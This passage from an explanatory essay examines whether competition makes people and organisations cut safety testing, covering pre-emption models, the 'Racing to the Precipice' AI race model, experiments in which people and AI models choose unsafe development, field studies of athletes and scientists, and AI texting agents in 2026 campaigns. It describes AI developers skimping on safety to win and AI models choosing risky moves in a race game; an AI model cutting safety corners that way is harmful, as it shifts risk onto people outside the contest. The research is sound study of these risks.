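If both teams plan to test for nine weeks, either can gain by stopping after eight. The other team would then do better to stop after seven, and so on down to three weeks, when deploying first gives no better chance of winning than deploying second. Competition cuts testing by two-thirds and raises the first agent's failure rate from 2% to 14%. Each team still wins half the time, so the extra failures mainly harm people outside the contest.

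Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, proved a general result of this kind for two firms. The threat of pre-emption makes firms adopt earlier, until the first to adopt earns no more than the second. This equality does not generally hold with more than two firms. They also showed that if the gain from pre-emption is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late. In the table's example, both teams would complete all nine weeks if being a week ahead added less than 1 point.

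The result depends on whether rivals can react to each other. An earlier model, Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), has the same basic trade-off: a firm that adopts first takes profit from its rival, while a firm that waits may pay less for the technology. But Reinganum's firms commit to their adoption dates in advance, and one adopts earlier than the other. Fudenberg and Tirole let each firm respond to what the other has done, which is closer to a campaign that can check its opponent's website every day.

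Real rivals also have a reason to wait that the table leaves out. They can learn from the first deployment, particularly if they plan to use the same model. If an opponent's agent invents a court case, a law firm learns something about its own agent without making the mistake itself. If such mistakes become public quickly, the second mover's position improves and the race to be first slows down.

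### A race in which precautions slow each team

In the timing example, the teams start equally capable. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams of different ability, with the first powerful AI as the prize. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

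A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. With $e = 0$, a team doesn't mind who wins. With $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so a team that would otherwise lose has nothing to lose by taking a risk. The underdog with an unreliable agent is in a similar position.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety slightly is a little more likely to win, but its victory would be more dangerous. These effects balance at $s = \mu/(en)$, capped at 1, which is complete safety. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team, with the same cap. At that level the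 second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster when $\mu = 2$.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

In this model, more enmity always increases the danger, while greater team capability (a higher $\mu$) reduces it because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is high. For example, with $\mu = 4$ and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two such teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

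Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised by the effect of information. The race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because a team that doesn't know it is behind, or that a rival is close, has less reason to cut corners. Public knowledge is usually the most dangerous, though it can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and $\mu$ are both low.

In a related laboratory study, *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016) asked participants whether most of 15 face-down cards were red or green. Participants could turn over between 5 and 15 cards, but checking more cards left them fewer rounds in which to score. They checked less under competitive pay than under non-competitive pay only when they could see their peers' strategies or scores. When they could see neither, they checked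 more under competitive pay.

The race model describes elections and lawsuits only loosely. In the model, luck affects only a team's initial capability, and precautions always slow teams down. The race also ends before anyone learns whether the winner's AI is safe, whereas a campaign's chatbot can fail in public a month before the vote and lose it the election, so the campaign has a competitive reason to be careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has since examined how people behave in a similar kind of race.

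### The effect of a model that nobody uses

A new AI model can change who gains from a negotiation even if neither side uses it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied this in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, using records of about 80,000 simulated games of bargaining, trade and persuasion between 13 language models. Two parties, Alice and Bob, each pick a model to act for them. A regulator picks the rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages, to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible.

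In one bargaining example, Alice initially earns 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a new model that either side may use. Under the existing rules she would use it and fairness would drop to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules that give a score of 0.990. Under those rules neither party chooses the new model, but Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

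They added one model at a time to every possible set of the others, which gave more than 50,000 comparisons for each type of game and each aim of the regulator. Many releases helped one party and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of these cases, depending on the game and the aim, nobody went on to use the new model. Letting the regulator ban one model made this outcome more common. In bargaining games with a regulator who wanted fairness, its share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, although larger bans eventually reduced it.

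These are calculations from simulated games, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old. The simulated regulator knows what every rule would lead to and changes the rules after each release, which real regulators seldom manage. This effect disappears if nobody changes the rules in response. Pre-emption can happen without a regulator. A campaign may cut its testing short because its opponent could deploy next week, even if the opponent never does.

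## Do people take more risk in competition experiments?

In the experiments by Kräkel and colleagues and by Nieken and Sliwka, underdogs mostly gambled when doing so would, in theory, help them. Other researchers have found that people in contests also gamble when it lowers their chance of winning, and a few have found that competition makes people more careful.

### Bets that lower the chance of winning

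Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed a contest in which nobody has a reason to gamble. Each contestant starts every round with a fresh 100 points and may bet any number of them in a lottery. The lottery pays four times the bet one time in five, and otherwise the contestant loses the bet. The contestant with the most points after the lottery wins a cash prize, the others get nothing, and a random draw settles ties. The contestants were 192 students in Stavanger, Norway, who played 15 rounds.

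The best bet is always zero. Suppose three of four contestants bet something. If the fourth bets nothing, they keep 100 points and win if the other three all lose the lottery, which happens with probability $0.8^3$, or about 51%. If the other three bet nothing, the fourth wins 25% of the time by also betting nothing, but only 20% of the time by betting, because they then have to win the lottery.

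A bet is therefore a mistake and can't be explained by a taste for risk. The prize is fixed, so a contestant either wins it or doesn't, and betting only makes winning less likely. Nobody is trying to catch up either, because everyone starts each round level. Betting on the same lottery would make sense with more contestants. If ten contestants all bet nothing, each wins 10% of the time, but a contestant who bets while the other nine don't wins 20% of the time.

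| Contest | Average bet | Students who bet something in round one | Bets of zero, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two contestants | 17.8 | 65% | 63% |
| Four contestants | 36.7 | 80% | 28% |
| Four, winner's total shown | 50.5 | 93% | 20% |
| Four, winner's total shown, lottery pays ten times the bet | 52.1 | 89% | 18% |

The students' average bets were almost the same whether the lottery paid ten times the bet, which doubles a bet on average, or four times, which loses a fifth of it on average. If they had misunderstood the task and were trying to collect points, they should have bet much more when it paid ten times. Eriksen and Kvaløy suspect that the students followed a rule of thumb that winners take risks, but they did not test this.

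The difference between two and four contestants is harder to interpret because betting is a worse mistake with two. Against rivals who bet nothing, a bet lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 20% with two contestants, but from 25% to 20% with four. Showing students the winner's total gives a cleaner comparison because it doesn't change the payoffs. It raised the average bet from 36.7 to 50.5. Average bets did not differ significantly in round one, before the students had seen any winners.

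Students who saw the winner's total did not see how much the losers had bet. The higher the winning total, the more the others tended to bet in the next round. A firm that hears about its rivals' successful AI agents, but not about the ones they withdrew, would get a similarly one-sided picture.

Some students learned to bet nothing as they gained experience. With two contestants, the share who bet nothing rose from 35% in the first round to 75% in the last. With four contestants and no information about the winner, it rose only from 20% to 28%. When students saw the winner's total and the lottery paid four times the bet, about a quarter never bet nothing. Their average bet rose from 67 in the first five rounds to 81 in the last five, a change just short of statistical significance.

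All four versions are contests, so they show what happens when a contest becomes more competitive, but not what the same students would have bet without a rival.

Under other contest rules, a gamble that loses on average can be a good strategy. In *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024), participants chose when to stop a project that tended to lose value, and the contest rewarded whoever stopped at the highest value. In theory, contestants should let losing projects run, because a middling value wins nothing. The theory also predicts the most waste when expected losses are moderate. The experiment did find risk-taking. Its contest is closer than the Stavanger lottery to the earlier example of an AI agent that loses points on average but raises a tied contestant's chance of winning.

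### Safe and unsafe steps in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Domingos and Han studied a contest in which taking risks can increase earnings. Pairs of online participants played rival companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

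Unsafe choices also created a private risk, which only the winner of a race faced. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game, and lost all their earnings from the race if it happened. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had half that chance of a setback.

The table shows average earnings when each player makes the same choice in every round.

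| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10% risk, Unsafe is the better of these two plans whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, matching the rival is better. Players can also mix the two, sometimes very profitably. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step. Even in the 90% version, that player's risk of a setback is only 10%, and their average earnings are about 99 units. Choosing Unsafe is therefore often sensible in this game, unlike betting in Stavanger.

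Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting their data, and the data supported neither. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often at 90% risk than at 60%, but after the first round the rate was 56% in both versions. They also expected choices to depend on participants' attitudes to risk, which they measured with a separate gambling task, but found no such link. In a 10% version that they added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than in either of the other two.

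The results about rivals and falling behind come from exploratory analysis, which Domingos and Han chose after seeing the data and which is therefore more likely to pick up chance patterns. Their main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level in the race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the payoffs, since always choosing Safe against an Unsafe rival earns very little.

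The evidence about falling behind is weaker. Domingos and Han estimated two full versions of their model, one of which includes each player's first choice in the race. In both, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both sides had chosen Safe, but the effect is statistically significant only in the version that includes the first choice (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 without it). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show slightly more Unsafe play by those who were ahead. In the type of model that Domingos and Han preregistered, neither the rival's last move (p = 0.057) nor the player's position (p = 0.064) has a significant effect at the usual 0.05 level.

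A player's position also depends partly on their own earlier choices, since people who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead. Domingos and Han warn against reading these links as cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself makes people act less safely.

### AI models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven AI models play the race for *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

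The models and people differed more than their averages show. Individual people's Unsafe rates covered almost the whole possible range at each level of risk, while most models stayed within a narrow band. Some models also responded to risk more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Gemini 3 Flash's Unsafe rate fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15% at every level.

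The model's instructions affected its choices more than any feature of the game did. Pham and colleagues told the model that the company's executive had one of six levels of risk tolerance, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious level to the least cautious raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company lets an AI model decide how much risk to take in a contest, the decision will therefore probably depend heavily on which model the company uses and how it words the instructions.

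The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players and no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the instructions described a risk-seeking executive, the rates were 50% when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues think this reversal may arise because players who often choose Unsafe take the lead by doing so. The same difficulty arises in the human data. Position made hardly any difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

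A model can make legal moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with 685 test answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a different and much smaller model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it was wrong 63% of the time when it had to work out the current state of the race, and 78% of the time when it had to update that state after a move. The seven models did not take this test, so these error rates can't be applied to them, but they are a reason to check that a model understands a game before treating its moves as strategy. How often Qwen chose Unsafe also varied, from never to about a third of the time, depending on the story the researchers used to describe the same race.

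### Rankings that carry no prize

Finance professionals sometimes take more risk when they are behind, even if their pay doesn't depend on how their rivals perform. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports experiments with 657 professionals and 432 students.

The 2016 version of *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, which covers 204 professionals, describes the investment game. Participants played in groups of six for eight periods, and professionals started with €90. In each period they divided their money between a safe asset, which earned 1.5%, and a risky one, which earned 3.6% on average with a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could borrow to put up to twice their wealth into the risky asset. To make high stakes affordable, the researchers gave each participant a 20% chance of being paid the final amount.

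In some groups, participants got no information about each other. In others, they saw an anonymous table of everyone's wealth and rank after each period, but their pay still depended only on their own wealth. In a third version, those who finished below average earned nothing from the game, and the rest earned more the higher they ranked.

Professionals who were behind took more risk when they saw a ranking table, whether or not rank affected their pay. Students responded to the ranking only when it affected their pay. In the 2016 version of the paper, the ranking also raised professionals' average risk-taking, but the published abstract reports an increase only for those who were behind.

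Unlike the betting contest and the race, this experiment has a comparison group without any competition. The extra risk wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the risky asset earned more on average. But the result suggests that people can treat absolute stakes as relative once they see a ranking. If so, a fund or a law firm near the bottom of an industry ranking might be more willing to try an unproven AI agent, even if it doesn't lose any clients because of its rank.

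### When competition makes no difference, or makes people more careful

The card-turning experiment by Brookins and colleagues resembles a decision about how long to test an agent, because participants had to make fewer guesses to make each one more accurate. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* reports the results for 400 students. Each had 100 card turns to use across a series of guesses, and scored a point for every right guess and lost one for every wrong one. Under non-competitive pay, a point was worth $1.50. Under competitive pay, it was worth $2.50 to the best student in each group of five, $0.50 to the worst and $1.50 to the other three.

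There is only weak evidence that competitive pay increased checking among students who knew nothing about their peers. They made about 1.2 fewer guesses than those under non-competitive pay, out of a typical 13, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Among students who got news of their peers, those under competitive pay checked less, making about one more guess. The difference between these two results is significant at the 1% level. Averaged over all versions of the experiment, competitive pay was associated with 0.5 more guesses after Brookins and colleagues controlled for students' earlier choices and luck, which isn't a significant difference.

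People who received news about their rivals took more risk in both the Stavanger contests and the finance rankings. Such news may affect risk-taking more than competitive pay does. If so, anonymous and secretive rivals might feel less pressure to cut short their testing of AI agents than rivals who can watch each other.

In the card experiment, turning over only five cards, the minimum, was the best strategy under either pay scheme for someone who cared only about average earnings. A guess after five cards is right about 71% of the time, and 20 such guesses earn about 8 points on average. Turning over all 15 cards guarantees a right answer but leaves time for fewer than seven guesses. The advantage of checking less depends on a wrong guess losing no more than a right one earns. In the earlier example of an AI agent, a failure loses twelve times as much as a success gains, which makes checking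 far more valuable.

Filippin and Gioia (2017, *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour*) varied how competitive a laboratory setting was while keeping the monetary incentives equivalent, and measured how much risk participants took afterwards. Participants were somewhat more cautious after competing, especially the men, but the difference was not significant. This counts against the idea that competing leaves people in a reckless mood. It doesn't show how people would behave during a contest they could win by gambling.

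The effect of the number of rivals on risk taking also varies. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared two-player and eight-player contests. In some, a better performance only improved the odds of winning, as extra tickets do in a raffle. In others, the best performance won outright. Players were particularly prone to take risks when there were eight of them and the best performance won outright. An election between two candidates meets only the second of these conditions.

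### Reputation, teams and harm to others

Participants in most of these games were anonymous and had no clients to lose. A lawyer who cites an invented court case may lose future work even after winning the current case, and that risk lowers the failure rate an underdog should tolerate. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) tested one kind of reputation by publicly announcing winners or losers. Among 330 finance professionals, the announcements had only a small effect on risk-taking, because those who were behind already took more risk for the sake of their self-image. But the announcements concerned success at investing, so the results don't show how people behave when the public may learn that they were careless.

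The participants also decided alone, usually within minutes. In a campaign or a trading firm, one person may propose an AI agent, another may test it and a third may have to answer for its mistakes. A cautious colleague could stop a bad gamble like the ones most students made in Stavanger. A team could also gamble more than any of its members would alone, if those who gain most from winning would not be blamed for a failure.

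In the development race, a setback takes away only the winner's own earnings of a few pounds. Domingos and Han list this as a limitation, since real safety failures often harm other people. For example, a campaign can win an election even if its chatbot gives out the wrong polling date and some voters miss their chance to vote. People might be more careful with a stranger's vote than with £2 of their own, or they might be less careful because someone else would bear the loss.

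## Do real contests produce more risk and hastier work?

Most laboratory contests last an hour or so and pay small sums. Athletes, fund managers and scientists compete for medals, bonuses and careers, and in a few of these contests researchers can measure how much risk people take or how carefully they work. Extra risk in these contests can have several causes. Contestants who need to catch up may want to gamble, while those who fear a rival will finish first may hurry and make more mistakes as a side effect. Contests may also attract people who would take risks anywhere. The cause matters for AI agents because a campaign that skips testing to be first might test properly if it knew its opponent couldn't deploy for a month, whereas one that wants to gamble would still skip it.

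### Weightlifters and the weights they announce

Weightlifters publicly announce the weight they will attempt, so their willingness to take risks is unusually easy to see. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. An athlete has three attempts at each of two lifts, and the best successful weight in each counts towards the total. A heavier bar adds more to the total if the lift succeeds, but each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point.

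Athletes in sixth place announced about 1.8 kg more than they would have in first place, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The extra weight shrank below sixth place and disappeared somewhere between eleventh and fifteenth. Similarly, the AI agent in the earlier model helps contestants who are slightly behind far more than those who are a long way behind. The extra weight changed most between first and second place, and between third and fourth, where the medals stop.

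The distance to rivals mattered as well. Compared with athletes who had close rivals on both sides, those with a rival just ahead and nobody close behind announced 1.2 kg more, while those with a rival close behind and nobody within reach ahead announced 1.2 kg less. Athletes also took more risk when more than half the field was within 10 kg of them.

Selection can't explain these results, because Genakos and Pagliero compared the same athlete at different stages of the same competition. Haste can't explain them either, because athletes gain nothing by lifting sooner. The athletes took only slightly more risk when their position made it useful, since an extra 1.8 kg lowers the chance of a successful lift by about two percentage points. Taking more risk doesn't show that they enjoyed it, because an athlete who is behind usually has to lift more to overtake anyone.

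With the same weight on the bar, an athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first. Success rates were also about 14 points lower when many rivals were close, and 13 points lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships. Genakos and Pagliero suspect psychological pressure. They found that tiredness, measured by the total weight an athlete had already attempted, explained very little.

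### Fund managers and soccer teams that are behind

Investors put a great deal of new money into top-ranked funds, but little more into middling funds than into poor ones. Gürtler, Struth and Thon explain in *Competition and Risk-Taking* (2022) that this gives managers who are behind a reason to buy riskier assets. Brown, Harlow and Starks in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996) and Chevalier and Ellison in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (1997) reported that funds doing relatively poorly by mid-year then became more volatile.

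Later studies cast doubt on this. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the pattern disappeared when he measured volatility from daily returns instead of monthly ones. In the 2003 study by Taylor mentioned earlier, leading managers took more risk than trailing ones. Fund managers, unlike weightlifters, don't announce their risks, so researchers have to infer them from returns, which also depend on luck and the market. The experiment by Kirchler and colleagues avoids this problem. Professionals who were behind did take more risk in it, but they were not managing real funds. If the original finding is right, it shows a preference for variance rather than haste, because buying volatile shares saves a manager no time.

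In professional soccer, being behind seems to make little difference. *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2013) studied ties that two teams play over two games, where chance decides which team has the advantage in the first game. It found no evidence that winning the first game helped a team in the second, as it might if being closer to the prize made the team try harder. Teams that lost the first game took negligible extra risk in the second. A soccer team may have few ways to add risk at short notice, whereas a weightlifter can ask for a heavier bar. A campaign that can rent an AI agent the same afternoon can also add risk quickly.

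### Speed and missed targets in biathlon

Biathletes ski five laps and shoot at five targets after each of the first four. They ski an extra 150-metre loop for every miss. Skiing hard just before shooting saves time but makes aiming harder. Gürtler and colleagues examined 130 World Cup races from 2016 to 2022 in which all the athletes were on the course together and the first to finish won. Athletes who skied one standard deviation faster on the last stretch before the final shoot then missed about 6% more shots.

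A rival within five seconds ahead made athletes ski that stretch about 0.2 standard deviations faster. A rival close behind had roughly a quarter of that effect. Combined with the shooting results, this means that a rival just ahead causes only about 1% more misses.

The hurry may have been sensible. In one men's race at the 2017 World Championships, skiing one standard deviation faster saved nearly 3 seconds and would have caused about 0.04 extra misses. Each miss adds 20 to 30 seconds, so the expected penalty was about one second. On those figures, skiing faster saves time on average, unless the effort also slows the last lap.

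This is evidence of haste, but some of the extra speed may not be deliberate. An athlete just behind another can shelter from the wind, which would also explain why rivals in front matter more than rivals behind. Gürtler and colleagues think shelter is an unlikely explanation because the effect was larger in the fourth lap than in the third, although air resistance should have been much the same in both. Selection is a weaker objection because they compared each athlete with the same athlete's other races that season. In their survey of 111 biathletes, those who said they liked risk skied faster before shooting, but taking this into account didn't change the effect of rivals.

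### How structural biologists race to publish

A company that skips tests on an AI agent accepts lower quality to finish sooner. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured this trade-off among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, build a model that fits the resulting pattern, and deposit the model in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish gets more of the credit, but the second still gets some. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that losing a race made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish at all.

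The archive checks every model with the same software, which makes it possible to judge how careful the work is separately from how interesting the topic is. That would be hard in most sciences. Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's measures into one quality index: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside for testing, and how many parts of the protein sit at implausible angles. They measured speed as the time between the X-ray experiment and the deposit, which averages 1.7 years in ordinary laboratories. This period excludes the months spent growing crystals but includes the time spent writing the paper.

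Hill and Stein counted two teams as competing if both worked on nearly identical proteins and the second had already deposited its model when the first team's became public. About 8% of the ordinary laboratories' proteins were in such a race. But scientists decide whether to hurry before they know if a rival exists, so Hill and Stein mostly compared proteins by their potential, which is the number of citations they would expect a protein's structure to attract, given its type, the organism it comes from and how many papers had already discussed it. Proteins with more potential attracted more rivals. About 10% of those at the 90th percentile were in a race, compared with 6% at the 10th.

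The table shows how much less time scientists spent on the more competitive proteins and how much lower the quality of their work was. The first three rows compare proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

| Comparison | Reduction in time | Reduction in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratories | 2.4 months | 0.7 |
| Projects led by the same scientist | 1.5 months (not significant) | 0.5 |
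| Ordinary laboratories, minus the change in publicly funded groups | 4.3 months | 0.4 |
| Human proteins and those of other species | 2 months | 0.2 |

A fall of 0.7 standard deviations would take a typical structure from the middle of the quality ranking to around the bottom quarter.

### Competition, difficulty or selection?

The structures of promising proteins might be of lower quality because those proteins are harder to work on. Large proteins are generally harder, but adjusting for size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. A stronger test uses structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to work out as many different structures as possible. These groups have less reason to care about being first, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall as much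 for more promising proteins in these groups as it does in ordinary laboratories.

For proteins of low potential, the publicly funded groups and ordinary laboratories produced work of similar quality. As potential rose, the publicly funded groups spent more time on each protein and ordinary laboratories spent less. Quality fell by about 0.3 standard deviations in the publicly funded groups, much less than in ordinary laboratories. Either the publicly funded groups compete a little too, or promising proteins are harder in ways that size doesn't capture. Hill and Stein attribute only the remaining 0.4 standard deviations of the decline in ordinary laboratories to competition, and consider this a cautious estimate.

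About three-quarters of the quality gap remains when comparing projects led by the same scientist. So if scientists who cut corners also choose the most promising projects, that explains at most a small part of the gap. Self-selection could matter more in the comparison with publicly funded groups, since people who dislike racing may prefer to work there.

Human proteins offer another test. Their medical uses make them 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. They are also slightly simpler on average than other proteins. Scientists finished their work on human proteins sooner, and the work was of lower quality. This shows the effect of competition only if there is no other reason for the difference in quality, which is hard to prove.

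However, when Hill and Stein simply compared proteins that were in a recorded race with those that weren't, the proteins in races took about five months less but were no worse in quality. They argue that recorded races are a poor measure of the threat scientists perceive, and their survey supports this. Structural biologists who imagined having early results for a project of only medium importance put the chance of a rival at 57%, while just 8% of proteins were in recorded races. If nearly everyone fears a rival, scientists without one may rush almost as much as those who have one.

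In an experiment that was also part of the survey, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They randomly told some that another team was almost certainly working on it and others that this was very unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Those who expected a rival also planned slightly fewer checks. Their overall score for six kinds of check was 3.4% lower, and their scores for repeating key experiments and running extra ones were 5% to 10% lower. In a wider survey of 8,237 scientists, expecting a rival shortened the planned time in every field, from ecology to social psychology.

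Because the scientists received their scenarios at random, neither difficulty nor selection can explain the difference. But only about one in ten of the structural biologists Hill and Stein contacted completed the survey, and they reported what they would do in a hypothetical situation. They planned to finish in a third less time while dropping very few checks. Some may have meant to work longer hours or put other projects aside, and some may not have wanted to admit that they would skip checks.

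These results also qualify a finding by Brookins and colleagues. In their study, students under competitive pay checked less only when they had news of their peers. Structural biologists hurry even though they keep their work secret, apparently because they assume someone else is working on the same protein. Secrecy between campaigns may therefore do little to protect testing.

Structural biologists mostly lack the competitive reason to be careful that campaigns have, because a low-quality protein structure still wins the race to publish. But a scientist who loses that race can usually still publish, whereas a losing candidate gets no seat. The pressure to be first could therefore be stronger in an election, if deploying early does win votes.

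### What the rushed work costs

Some rushed structures are detailed enough to show what a protein does but not to design a drug. A common guideline for drug design calls for a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or finer (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures don't meet it. Fewer drugs target proteins whose best available structure doesn't meet this standard.

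Later teams recover about three-quarters of the lost quality, judging by the best version of each structure that anyone eventually deposited. But a better structure usually needs a new crystal and a new experiment. In Hill and Stein's example, a scientist can spend a year on a good structure or six months on a poor one. If the scientist takes six months, someone else must later spend the full year, so the good structure takes 18 months of work in total.

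They estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971, at $80,000 to $160,000 per structure. The lower half of the range is easier to defend, because the highest figure includes about 34,000 repeat structures that don't count as improvements on the original. Leaving those out gives a range of $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion. Even some of the improved versions might have appeared without racing, for example because equipment got better.

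An AI agent should usually be cheaper to repair than a protein structure, since a developer can often fix a fault without starting again. But a repair doesn't undo harm the agent has already caused, and faults can last a long time if nobody has a reason to look for them. When someone did improve a protein structure, the first better version took an average of 3.1 years to appear. Later teams and their funders paid for most of the extra work, while the scientists who had hurried kept the credit for being first.

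## Do close elections push campaigns to use AI agents early?

There appears to be no data on whether close races led campaigns to use AI agents earlier or less carefully. In the 2026 US midterms, campaigns and their allies began using AI agents to text voters, and neither they nor the vendors seem to have published failure rates. But the best-documented users were in lopsided races.

### How a texting agent works

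A campaign gives the vendor its candidate's biography, policies and event details. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, given this approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The voter receives a short opening text. If the voter replies, the agent answers questions, asks some of its own and records what the voter cares about. Some agents also try to change the voter's mind.

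The Republican strategist Eric Wilson says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person writes and sends the opening text in almost all cases. But at the vendor Convos, the agent sends the opening texts itself, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Either way, the agent handles most of what follows. Some systems pass difficult cases to staff, such as the one Mitchell (2026) describes in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*, which replies in the candidate's voice and hands over sensitive exchanges.

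A model working from approved material can still give inaccurate replies, because it composes an answer to each new question and can misread a document or fill a gap with something false. A campaign could have someone approve every reply, but it would then lose much of the speed and scale it is paying for.

### How many voters the agents reached

The largest documented use came before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that over 10,000 people responded, and Deseret News (2026) reports more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. If both figures count the same thing, about one recipient in a hundred replied.

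Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Its partner Marty Santalucia also said that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both figures could be right if many people received several texts, or if the company doesn't count replies such as "stop" as conversations. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than a hundred in 2026. By July it was about halfway to that goal.

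These figures cover messages and conversations, not errors. An agent that gave a wrong answer in 1% of 20,000 conversations would misinform 200 voters. Nathan Rifkin, who helps run the progressive texting company Scale to Win, told NPR that chatbots can give false information and that people can lead them to say "some pretty horrific things". Such replies would be worse in the candidate's own voice.

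NPR, Deseret News and Wisconsin Public Radio describe such risks but no case in which a campaign's texting agent misled a voter. Deseret News does report that in 2024 ChatGPT, a general chatbot, recommended a candidate to a Utah consultant because of a Donald Trump endorsement that didn't exist. The lack of reported failures is weak evidence that campaign agents are reliable, because the conversations are private and vendors say their clients avoid publicity.

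### AI-generated ads are a different case

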